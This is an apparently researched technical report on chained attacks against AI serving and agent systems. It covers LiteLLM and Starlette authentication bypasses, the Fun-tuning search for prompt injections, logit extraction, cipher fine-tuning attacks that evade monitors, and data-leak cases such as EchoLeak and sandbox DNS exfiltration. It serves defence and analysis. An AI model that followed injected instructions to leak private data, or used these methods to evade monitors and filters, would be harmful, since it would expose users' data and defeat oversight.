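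In LiteLLM versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7, the test functions started whatever program the caller named. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, LiteLLM checked that the caller had a valid key but did not check the caller's role. Anyone with a low-privilege key, such as an employee meant only to send prompts, could therefore run commands on the gateway's machine. runZero's *Latest LiteLLM vulnerabilities* notes that these commands ran with the rights of the LiteLLM process, which runs as root in the official container images. The attacker also gained access to the model providers' keys stored by the gateway.

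In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, discussed the same test functions under a related identifier, CVE-2026-30623. They wrote that unauthenticated users could not exploit the flaw because the functions were behind LiteLLM's authentication. This was a reasonable assessment of the test functions alone, but it depended on the authentication working.

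#### How a web header removed the need for a key

LiteLLM handles web requests with FastAPI, which is built on another framework, Starlette. Each request contains a path, such as the address of a management function, and a *Host header*, a line that names the website the client wants to reach. Starlette used the actual path to choose which function to run. It also rebuilt the full web address from the Host header and the path for other code to use.

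Starlette did not reject invalid characters in the Host header when it rebuilt a request's address. X41 D-Sec's *Request Host Header not Validated in Starlette* explains that an attacker could use such characters to make the rebuilt address contain a different path from the one requested. LiteLLM's authentication code read the rebuilt address, so it could treat the request as one for a public page, which needs no key, while the framework ran a protected management function.

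An attacker who can choose a request's Host header can carry out both parts of this chain with a single request. The header causes LiteLLM's authentication code to check a different route from the one that runs, which gives the attacker access to the management interface without a key. The connection test then lets the attacker execute code. Starlette should have validated the header, LiteLLM's authentication code should have checked the route that would run, and the test functions should have checked the caller's role.

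On 1 June 2026, the security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that attackers can combine a command-execution flaw in LiteLLM (CVE-2026-42271) with a flaw in Starlette (CVE-2026-48710). *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* reports that the combination lets them run code without credentials on LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 with Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier. Attackers have used the LiteLLM flaw, but Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* found no confirmation that they combined it with the Starlette flaw.

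X41 D-Sec discovered the Starlette flaw during an audit of vLLM, according to SecWest's *BadHost*. In *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*, nic-lovin describes reporting it independently in February 2026. Starlette's developers released a fix on 21 May, so the flaw was not yet public when Dholakia and Jaffer wrote their assessment.

#### Exposed gateways and the proxies in front of them

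Some attackers did not need the Starlette flaw, because the requirement for a valid key offered no protection on some LiteLLM gateways. Corgea, an application-security company, cites a test by Wiz of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet, in which 294 (9.6 per cent) accepted the default master key or required no authentication.

The maintainers give conflicting impressions of how many gateways the Host-header bypass affected. The advisory text in GitLab's database says that most deployments are unaffected because a proxy or load balancer in front of LiteLLM validates or rewrites the header. But LiteLLM's *Fixed in 1.84.0+* warns that some proxies forward the client's header unchanged, and says that operators should treat filtering as only a temporary measure. SecWest adds that research and test installations often have no such proxy.

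LiteLLM's warning seems the better guide for an individual operator because, even if most gateways sit behind a proxy, that proxy may not reject malformed headers. An operator who cannot upgrade immediately would have to test the proxy's configuration.

#### A separate way into MCP tools

CVE-2026-59822 affected a different MCP interface, through which clients use tools already connected to the gateway. Requests to this interface can carry a token in an authorisation header, either a LiteLLM key or a credential for the outside service behind a tool. LiteLLM should pass the service credential on for that service to check.

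If a token failed LiteLLM's own check, vulnerable versions could assume that it was meant for an outside service, replace the failed result with an empty authorisation record, and continue. They did not check whether the tool's server used that kind of outside credential. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an attacker with a made-up token could list the gateway's tools and call them. An attacker who started with only a connection could therefore use whatever services those tools could reach.

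An attacker can exploit this flaw without the connection test or the Starlette bypass, but the flaw alone does not let them run commands on the gateway. The impact depends on the tools, since an attacker would gain little from one that searches public web pages but could get private records from one that queries a customer database.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* describes an earlier flaw in the same authentication code. LiteLLM mishandled errors from the key check, which allowed an attacker to reach some MCP servers. The developers fixed this flaw in version 1.81.16, but the later one remained until 1.84.0.

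#### What the LiteLLM fixes changed

LiteLLM's developers fixed the connection test in version 1.83.7 by allowing only administrators to use it. In version 1.84.0, they changed the authentication code to read the path that the framework uses to choose a function. They later found and corrected other places in the gateway that read the rebuilt address. Starlette 1.0.1 deals with the problem earlier by validating the Host header and using the server's own address if the header is malformed, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710*.

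Version 1.84.0 also changed how LiteLLM handles tokens for MCP tools. According to CyberExperts, LiteLLM now forwards an unrecognised token only if the target server's configuration requires one, and rejects the request if it cannot identify the server.

The table below compares combinations of versions for a gateway without a protective proxy.

| Installed software | Who can use the connection test | Host-header bypass | Made-up token for MCP tools |
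|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM before 1.83.7, Starlette 1.0.0 | Any key holder, or an outsider through the bypass | Open | Accepted |
| LiteLLM before 1.83.7, Starlette 1.0.1 | Any key holder | Closed | Accepted |
| LiteLLM 1.83.7, Starlette 1.0.0 | Administrators | Open | Accepted |
| LiteLLM 1.83.7, Starlette 1.0.1 | Administrators | Closed | Accepted |
| LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later | Administrators | Closed | Rejected |

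Updating only Starlette breaks the chain for outsiders, but anyone with a key can still run commands. Updating only to LiteLLM 1.83.7 stops ordinary key holders from doing so, but outsiders may still reach other management functions. LiteLLM advises operators of exposed gateways to replace any keys created during the exposure, which suggests that an attacker might have issued new ones. An attacker who could create an administrator's key this way would pass the role check on the connection test. This route is hypothetical, and Horizon3.ai does not list version 1.83.7 among those affected by its chain.

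Horizon3.ai recommended updating to LiteLLM 1.83.7 and Starlette 1.0.1, which is enough to break the chain it tested. An operator who made only these two updates would still have the separate token flaw. In the attack graph, the updates block every path to running commands through the connection test, but they leave a path to using the gateway's tools.

### Values that another interface should have protected

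In all three systems, a legitimate function accepted a value without checking it because the design relied on another part of the system to keep the value secret or correct. The table below shows where this happened. These design assumptions are inferred from how the software behaved.

| Function | Value it accepted | Assumption behind the design |
|---|---|---|
| Triton's shared-memory API | The name of a memory region | Clients know only the names of their own regions |
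| Triton's internal messaging | Pointers and messages in shared memory | Only Triton's own processes can write there |
| Ollama's model conversion | The declared size of a tensor | The file supplies as much data as it declares |
| Ollama's push function | A finished model file | The file contains only a model |
| LiteLLM's connection test | The program to start | The authentication code admits only people entitled to run it |
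| LiteLLM's authentication code | The path in the rebuilt web address | The framework will run the function at that path |
| LiteLLM's interface for MCP tools | A token that failed the key check | The outside service will check it |

Many of these assumptions hold in normal use. A Triton client does not need an internal name, and a web browser sends a valid Host header. Tests that use only normal requests would therefore pass. To find the problem, a tester has to supply a value that the interface should never receive and check whether the function rejects it.

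Fixing the function that uses a leaked or altered value tends to block more attacks than fixing the interface that leaked or altered it. For instance, a role check on LiteLLM's connection test works whether an attacker got an ordinary key from a colleague or found it in a public file. But the function may lack the information needed for a check. Ollama's push function cannot easily detect whether numbers in a model file are fragments of a conversation, so Ollama's developers had to fix the conversion that put them there.

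### Scores for single flaws and for chains

CVSS base scores only partly describe these chains. Some of the scores below use version 3 and others use version 4.0, so small differences between systems' scores mean little.

| Flaw | Score alone | Result of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Triton: a large request causes an information leak | 7.5 | Full control without credentials |
| Triton: out-of-bounds write | 8.1 | Same chain |
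| Triton: out-of-bounds read | 5.9 | Same chain |
| Ollama: out-of-bounds read | 9.1 | Theft of private data without credentials |
| LiteLLM: connection test starts programs | 8.7 | Code execution without credentials, scored 10.0 |
| Starlette: unvalidated Host header | 6.5 or 7 | Same chain |

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the severity scores for the three Triton flaws on separate pages: *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) for the leak, *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) for the write and *CVE-2025-23334* (2025) for the read. None of the scores is in the critical range. Wiz called the chain critical but did not give it a combined score.

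The 8.1 score already includes some of the chain's severity. NKI's *CVE-2025-23319*, a record from Hungary's cybersecurity agency, rates the possible damage as high in every category, with no account needed for the attack. It also rates the attack's complexity as high, which lowers the score. Under CVSS version 3.1, complexity can be rated high because the attacker must first collect a secret from the target. Another flaw in the same chain supplies such a secret, the leaked region name. If the complexity were low and nothing else changed, the score would be 9.8.

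That figure may overstate the ease of the attack, since corrupting memory in a controlled way takes skill even after the name is known. An engineer at Trail of Bits found two other Triton flaws, both scored 9.8. The engineer could crash the server with a request of about 3 megabytes but, after systematic attempts, found no way to run code. An operator who sorted Triton's flaws by score would therefore have ranked these two, which had not been shown to allow a takeover, above all three parts of the chain that Wiz described. In this case the order made little practical difference, because version 25.07 fixed both sets of flaws.

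The Starlette flaw's severity score depends on which software the analyst rates. SecWest reports that Starlette's advisory gave it 6.5, treating it as a mismatch between two paths within a library. X41 D-Sec scored it 7 under CVSS version 4.0, which rates damage to the vulnerable component separately from damage to other systems. X41 rated the damage to Starlette as none and the possible damage to the confidentiality and integrity of other systems as high.

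SecWest argues that the lower figure greatly understates the danger, because applications use the rebuilt address to decide who may reach their most sensitive functions. But a library's maintainer cannot assess every application built on it, and an application that never uses the address for security decisions may be unaffected. LiteLLM did use it that way, and the resulting flaw later received its own identifier. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) scores that flaw at 9.8 under version 3 and 9.5 under version 4.0. INCIBE dates the record to 22 June, a month after Starlette released its fix, so until then an operator relying on published scores would have seen only the library's rating.

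Horizon3.ai's score of 10.0 rates the flaws in combination, as FIRST allows. The connection test makes the damage possible, and the Starlette flaw lets an attacker cause it without an account. Horizon3.ai did not publish the individual ratings behind the score, so readers cannot check how it reached the maximum.

Ollama's severity score of 9.1 indicates a serious attack, but it covers only the out-of-bounds read. The push function has no score because it worked as its developers intended. An operator relying on a list of known flaws would therefore find the patch for the read but would not learn that the data left through the push function.

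Flaws with the same severity score can contribute differently to an attack. The Hacker News describes two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater, each scored at 7.7, that an attacker could exploit by controlling the updater's responses. One is a missing signature check, which lets the attacker's program run until the next genuine update replaces it. The other lets the attacker save the program in the folder whose contents Windows runs at login, so it survives later updates. Both flaws are exploited through the same interface, so this is not an attack that combines interfaces, but it shows why an operator should examine each flaw in a chain before deciding which to fix first. Fixing only the folder flaw would still let the attacker run code until the next genuine update, while a working signature check would reject the unsigned program.

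## How fine-tuning and probability outputs help attacks on the model

The chains in Triton, Ollama and LiteLLM relied on flaws that developers could patch, but an attacker can also combine functions that work as documented. A fine-tuning endpoint reports how well training is going, and an inference API may report the probability the model gave each word. Developers need these numbers, but an attacker can use them to see how the model responds to particular text and improve an attack. Fine-tuning can also train the model to interpret harmful requests that the provider's filters cannot.

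### A training loss as a measure of distance

A developer who fine-tunes a model supplies pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For each pair, the service calculates a *loss*, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired output. The usual formula adds the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the output's tokens and reverses the sign:

loss = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ)

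Suppose the desired output has three tokens. If the model gives each one a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 6.9. If it gives each one 0.5, the loss is about 2.1. In both cases the model will probably write something else, so a person who sees only its replies can't easily tell the two apart. The lower loss shows that the model is much closer to producing the desired output in the second case.

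Seeing a loss for each attempt helps an attacker write prompt injections. Most failed injections look alike from outside, but the losses show which one came closest to working, so the attacker can build on it.

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) obtained such a signal from Google's fine-tuning API for its Gemini models. They submitted candidate injections as training inputs and the reply they wanted as the output. Training normally changes the model, which would distort the comparison between candidates, so they set the *learning rate*, which controls the size of each change, to almost zero. The API reported the same losses for every learning rate they tried between about 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻¹³, which suggests the model stayed effectively the same.

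The signal was noisy because Gemini's loss included an unknown amount that varied with the input, and the API returned the losses in shuffled order. But the shuffle was the same for every job of a given size, so Labunets and colleagues could work it out once and reuse it, though about 7 to 8 per cent of the recovered positions were wrong. When the desired output was short, the candidate with the lowest loss was usually among the best few of ten, though not always the best.

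### From the fine-tuning endpoint to someone else's assistant

The search starts with a human-written injection, such as an instruction to ignore the user's question, and places 20 adjustable tokens before it and 20 after it. In each round, one fine-tuning job compares 1,000 variants to find the most promising of the 40 positions, and another compares 1,000 tokens for that position. If no variant has a lower loss, the search keeps the current text. It runs for 45 rounds with two fresh starts, so each injection takes 90 fine-tuning jobs.

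The attacker then puts the finished text in a web page, an email or a code comment and waits for someone's assistant to read it. The attack chains two interfaces, since the attacker produces the text using the fine-tuning endpoint and the victim's application passes it to the model through the inference interface. The attacker needs only an ordinary developer account, and the attack can work even if the victim has never used fine-tuning.

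Labunets and colleagues tested the method on 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests from Meta. Each injection was inside material that Gemini had to summarise or analyse. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an attack as a failure if Gemini mentioned that something had overridden the user's request, even if it followed the injected instruction. As a control, they also ran the search with random numbers instead of losses.

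| Gemini model | Original injections | Search with random numbers | Search with losses | Time for each injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% | 15 hours |
| 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% | 60 hours |

The losses added about 21 percentage points for each model. The rest of the improvement, a little under half, came from adding random tokens and keeping the version that worked best. An attacker could do this through the inference API alone, so removing the loss signal would weaken the attack but not return its success rate to the original level.

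The results also varied with the injected task. Instructions to send the user to a fake password-reset page succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20 per cent on 1.0 Pro. When Labunets and colleagues reused text prepared for 1.5 Flash against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 85.5 per cent for the random control. The newer model seems to have been easy to mislead even without the losses.

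The attack cost little. Google charged nothing for fine-tuning jobs in November 2024, so the attacker paid only for the test prompts, at 18 cents per injection on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 2 cents on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Google had earlier reported success rates of 0 to 9 per cent for an automated search that used 15 million queries, but that search looked for text that would work across many cases, which is harder than tailoring a text to each one.

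### Whether the signal is still available

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate in the Gemini API to 0.001 and the minimum batch size to four. A *batch* is the group of examples the service processes before it reports a loss. Google said that with at least four examples in a batch, attackers could no longer match each loss to one input.

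According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, none of the API's models has supported fine-tuning since Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash in May 2025, although Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, still does. Labunets and colleagues had found that Vertex AI accepted learning rates as low as 10⁻⁴⁵. They could not recheck this in April 2025 because of authorisation errors, so it is unclear whether the signal is still available there.

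OpenAI began enforcing a minimum learning-rate setting of 10⁻⁵ around January 2025, before receiving any report from Labunets and colleagues. It is now closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, those with no recent use of a tuned model lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI does not give security as the reason. Customers can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models, so an attacker's altered model could also remain usable after the fine-tuning endpoint closes.

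### Two harmless options that reveal a model's scores

Before writing each token, a language model calculates a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Providers usually keep the full set of logits private.

In early 2024, OpenAI's API had a *logit bias* option that let developers add a number to a token's logit, for example to discourage a word. Another option reported the *log-probabilities* (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two options together revealed all the logits, except for a constant added to all of them that doesn't affect the probabilities.

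Let z be a token's original logit and y its reported log-probability. The attacker picks a reference token that is already the most likely one, then adds a bias b to another token, i, that is large enough to bring it into the top five. The API reports:

y_i = z_i + b − log S

y_ref = z_ref − log S

S is the total from the softmax calculation. The attacker does not know S, but it is the same in both lines and disappears when the attacker subtracts one from the other:

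y_i − b − y_ref = z_i − z_ref

For example, suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with logits of 5 for the reference and 1 for the other, and the attacker adds a bias of 10 to the other token. The API reports log probabilities of about −6.0025 for the reference and −0.0025 for the other token. The attacker calculates −0.0025 − 10 + 6.0025 = −4, which is the true difference between the original logits (1 − 5).

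Each query can cover four tokens as well as the reference, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries. The danger comes from combining the two options, so a reviewer who approved each one separately could have missed it. This is not a combined attack as defined earlier, because both options belong to the inference API.

### Why the logits reveal the model's width

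The last layer of the model computes the logits by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, by a fixed matrix W. The length of the hidden state, h, is the model's hidden width, and W has one row for each token and h columns. In the LLaMA models, for example, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

A toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden width of two returns five logits for each prompt, but every set of five is a weighted sum of the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two independent sets, every later set is a weighted sum of those two. The number of independent sets is called the *rank*, and here it is at most two.

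The same applies to a full-size model. If H is the matrix of hidden states for all the attacker's prompts, the collected logits form the matrix Q = WH, whose rank is at most h. With more than h varied prompts, the rank is exactly h if W and H both have rank h. The attacker knows only differences from a reference logit, but each difference still depends on the same h numbers, so the matrix of differences also has rank at most h.

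Computers store numbers with limited precision, and the resulting rounding errors make every set of logits look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore calculated *singular values*, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. For five of the six open models they tested, the drop gave the model's width to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

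The same calculation also recovers W, up to an unknown transformation. Carlini and colleagues measured the width of five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed every result.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
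| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, version 1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. But *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

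The stolen layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the other layers. But the width gives competitors a clue to the model's total size, which providers often keep secret.

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after the disclosure to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop it, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model just starts to output that token. The bias required reveals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The most efficient version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API offered both log-probabilities and logit bias.

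### Fine-tuning that teaches the model a code

Fine-tuning can also change the model under attack. A provider normally screens training data for harmful content and then filters prompts and replies when the customer uses the model. These checks work only if they can decode what the model can decode. In an encoded fine-tuning attack, the customer first trains the model on harmless text to teach it a private code, then on harmful requests and answers written in that code. The customer can then send coded requests through the inference API and receive coded answers. Some codes look like ordinary writing, such as poetry.

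*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) introduces CIFR, a benchmark for comparing ways to detect these attacks. The benchmark includes seven attacks that use different codes, and harmless fine-tuning jobs for general chat, protein research and copying the skills of a stronger model. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on each dataset and measured how often four monitors recognised harmful prompts.

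| Monitor | Worst result on a code | Best result on a code | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0.2% | Cannot read the codes |
| A separate frontier model | 45.8% | 100% | May miss a code that looks like normal text |
| The tuned model, asked to check the prompt itself | 87.4% | 99.9% | The attacker trained it |
| A probe of the model's internal activity | 96.8% | 100% | Needs access to that activity |

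A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It doesn't need to decode the prompt because the fine-tuned model has already done so. The probe's lowest score, 96.8 per cent, was on one of the three codes that Youstra and colleagues had left out of its training.

These results are strong, but Youstra and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the probe. They also dropped two codes that were more secure from the benchmark because the tuned model could not write harmful answers in them. They expect future models to learn more sophisticated codes, so the seven in CIFR may be easier to detect than the ones an attacker would use on a current model.

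It is also unclear how much a probe must learn about codes in advance. In the CIFR tests, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, but adding a single family of codes to its training helped greatly. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for a different type of probe. It measured the chance that the probe would score a harmful text above a harmless one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. This was about 60 per cent when the model could not read the codes, and rose to as much as 98.85 per cent after fine-tuning taught the model to read them, without retraining the probe. The experiments used different probes and measures, so a provider would be safer including codes in the probe's training.

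### Testing a tuned model before its release

A provider can instead test each tuned model before letting the customer use it. An ordinary safety benchmark misses many of these attacks because the model still refuses harmful requests written in plain language, so the tester has to write requests in the form the attacker would use.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to look for adversarial fine-tuning. The agent could read the training data, query both the original and fine-tuned models, and run programs. In one audit, it learned a code from three training examples and sent both models the same harmful question in that code. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

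Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of eight attacks and five harmless models. With a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of audits, an auditing agent detected 56.2 per cent of the attacks, compared with 19.4 per cent for a standard benchmark alone. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate based on only 100 audits of harmless models. When the threshold allowed no false alarms, the detection rate fell to 6.2 per cent for the agent with every tool, while an agent with fewer tools reached 45.3 per cent.

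Some false alarms pointed to real problems. For example, a model that Egler and colleagues fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Honest customers can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so a provider has to decide whether to block them too. Egler and colleagues say their agent needs more work before providers can rely on it.

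Two later methods try to reveal the change in the model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an adapter that gets a tuned model to report behaviours it has learned. On nine models with encoded training, the method identified the hidden behaviour in 57.8 per cent of attempts and at least once for seven of the nine. It revealed that a model had stopped refusing harmful requests but did not mention the code. The 57.8 per cent figure can't be compared directly with the one from Egler and colleagues, because an attempt counted as a success if the behaviour appeared in a list of five suspected behaviours.

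*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that uses text to approximate the effect of fine-tuning. In tests with four codes on two open models, it recovered harmful instructions from the encoded data. A provider could read such instructions without knowing the code.

### What honest developers lose

Rounding the reported numbers or adding noise to them affects every user. Light rounding would probably not stop the Fun-tuning search, which needs only a rough ranking of candidates and already worked with a noisy loss. Heavy rounding would hide more from the attacker but also hide small improvements from a developer deciding when to stop training. Carlini and colleagues warn that enough noise to protect the logits could make a model less useful.

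Delaying the release of training losses would slow a Fun-tuning attacker more than most developers. The attacker's search consists of three separate runs of 15 rounds, and each round needs two fine-tuning jobs in sequence. If a provider held back each job's losses for a day, even an attacker who ran all three runs at once would need 30 days instead of a few hours. A developer who tests five settings in parallel would wait one day, but could lose most of that day if the training had failed in its first minutes. Delaying log-probabilities would be less practical, because applications often need them together with the reply.

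Removing a function harms customers the most. Developers use logit bias to keep output to a required format or to imitate the effect of fine-tuning. A list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack and preserve some of these uses. Full probability outputs also help customers check on their provider. Finlayson and colleagues used them to detect certain kinds of model update and to identify which model had produced an output. When fine-tuning disappeared from the Gemini API, customers could no longer start new jobs, and one user reported that models they had already tuned had stopped working, in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*.

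A provider can often block a risky combination of options while keeping each one available separately. In 2023, OpenAI stopped developers from requesting log-probabilities together with an option that repeated the prompt in the output, but let them keep using each separately. Carlini and colleagues suggest the same rule for logit bias and log-probabilities. They estimate that their attack is ten times cheaper when it can use both together. The rule would therefore raise the price of measuring GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from about $200 to $2,000, which may deter a curious outsider but not a rival company.

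Fun-tuning is harder to handle this way because the combination involves two different customers. The provider can't forbid a victim's application from reading a web page that someone else prepared, so it can only refuse unusual training settings. Labunets and colleagues object to limits on learning rates because small and large datasets need different rates, and low rates often make training more stable. These reasons don't justify the rates used in their attack, which were so low that the model learned nothing. A minimum just above those rates would hardly affect honest developers. Google's minimum of 0.001 is far higher and could exclude some useful settings.

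Testing every tuned model preserves all these options, but it delays each release and produces false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. At the rates Egler and colleagues measured, a provider would catch about 56 of them and flag about 999 honest jobs, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. Someone would have to review the false alarms while those customers waited, and about 44 harmful models would still reach the inference API.

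## Attacks that pass through tool connectors

The injections that Labunets and colleagues refined are only text, but they do harm when the assistant that reads them can access private data and send it out. Tool connectors often provide both abilities. The attacker needs neither an account nor a software flaw like those in LiteLLM's MCP interface, because the attack can succeed while every connector works as its developers intended.

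### How text becomes an action

A tool call, such as a mail search for the word "contract", is text that the model writes in an agreed format to name a tool and its inputs. A program around the model reads this text and calls the connector, so anything that influences what the model writes can influence what the connector does. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard the model as an "untrusted code generator", whose output the system must check before executing.

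The model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which contains the operator's instructions, the user's question and any stranger's email that a tool has returned. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, but the model may still follow an instruction in the email.

Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail about a contract. One message, from a stranger, contains a request to look up the company's lowest acceptable price and enter it in a form on a website. The model treats this as part of the job and calls a file connector to find the price and a web connector to submit the form. The mail connector checks that the manager may read the mailbox, the file connector checks that the manager may open the price list, and the web connector checks that the company permits form submissions. All three checks pass correctly, but no connector receives the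 information that a stranger's text led to the file and web calls.

The leak requires three conditions at once: the attacker's text reaches the model, the model can access private data, and some channel can carry that data out. In an attack graph, removing any one of these conditions cuts every path to the leak. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in his commentary on EchoLeak, the case described below.

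An attack can send data out through a feature that people don't usually think of as a tool, such as a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which an email made the assistant search the victim's inbox and write the results in invisible characters inside a clickable link. The data was sent only if the victim clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon addressed a similar weakness in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

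### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) did not require the victim to click anything. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files and Teams chats, and outsiders cannot query it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security research group Aim Labs could still extract a company's data by sending an employee one email.

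Copilot first had to retrieve the email. Retrieval systems commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then select the passages closest to the question. A short email would match few questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section. If the system split the email into passages, each section could match a question on its own.

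Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier that looked for prompt injection. An attacker's email passed because it addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The instructions were to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address that belonged to the attacker. When an employee later asked the model about a topic in the email, the model read the email alongside the company's own documents.

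Ravia calls this step an *LLM scope violation*, meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few rights getting a more powerful program to open files on its behalf.

Copilot could not send email, so the attacker had to send the data out in a web address. Copilot removed external links from its replies, but only if they were written in the most common way. Markdown, the notation that many chat programs use for formatting, also allows the address to go on a separate line, and Copilot did not remove links written that way. A victim would still have had to click such a link, but the same notation also worked for images, which browsers load without a click.

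Microsoft's *content-security policy*, a list of the domains from which a page may load material, then blocked the image. The list included Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs found a SharePoint function that would fetch any outside address, but only after the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams function did the same without an invitation. The browser could request an "image" from Teams, which would fetch the attacker's address with the secret in it, and the attacker could then read the secret in a server log. The email also contained an instruction not to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

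The last column below is an inference from how the controls behaved.

| Control | What it examined | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Incoming text | Later controls would stop the data from leaving if it missed an injection |
| Link removal | External addresses in Copilot's reply | The chat window would not accept addresses in a notation that the filter missed |
| Content-security policy | The domain of each image | Services on approved domains would not pass requests to other domains |
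| Source references | Nothing; they showed the user which documents Copilot had used | The model would name every document that influenced it |

The link filter would have passed a test with ordinary links, and the content-security policy would have passed a test with an unknown domain. Microsoft also had an obvious reason to approve Teams, since Copilot draws on material there. But the Teams function meant that permission to load a picture from Microsoft also allowed data to be sent anywhere.

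Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no affected customers. According to Ravia, company administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 and NVD at 7.5, although both described an attack that needs neither an account nor any action by the victim.

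Reddy and Gujral (2025) list in *EchoLeak* the defences they expect to stop each step. They predict that several of these, including a stricter content-security policy, would prevent the automatic leak, but that labelling external text would not. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that separating external text could have blocked EchoLeak. They worked from public accounts and ran no experiments, so the list is a starting point for tests.

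In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in a Gmail message made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool find private details in the inbox and visit a web address containing them. A content-security policy would not have stopped the attack, because such a policy governs only what a browser loads, and the request came from OpenAI's servers. Monitoring by the victim's employer might also have recorded nothing. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

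### A code sandbox that could still look up names

Many assistants have a connector that runs code, for example to calculate totals from a spreadsheet. Amazon's version, the Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, runs each session in a small virtual machine. Amazon originally advertised the interpreter's Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that data could still get out.

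The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. If a local DNS server has no record of an address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner can therefore receive data hidden in the names that a machine looks up and send back instructions hidden in the addresses in the replies. When BeyondTrust tried to open a web page from the sandbox, the connection failed, but the DNS lookup reached BeyondTrust's server.

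BeyondTrust then built a full attack with test data, hiding instructions in a spreadsheet. A model that reads such a file as part of its prompt may include the instructions in the code it writes, and the sandbox then runs that code. BeyondTrust could use DNS alone to send commands to the sandbox and read customer records and keys from Amazon's S3 storage service.

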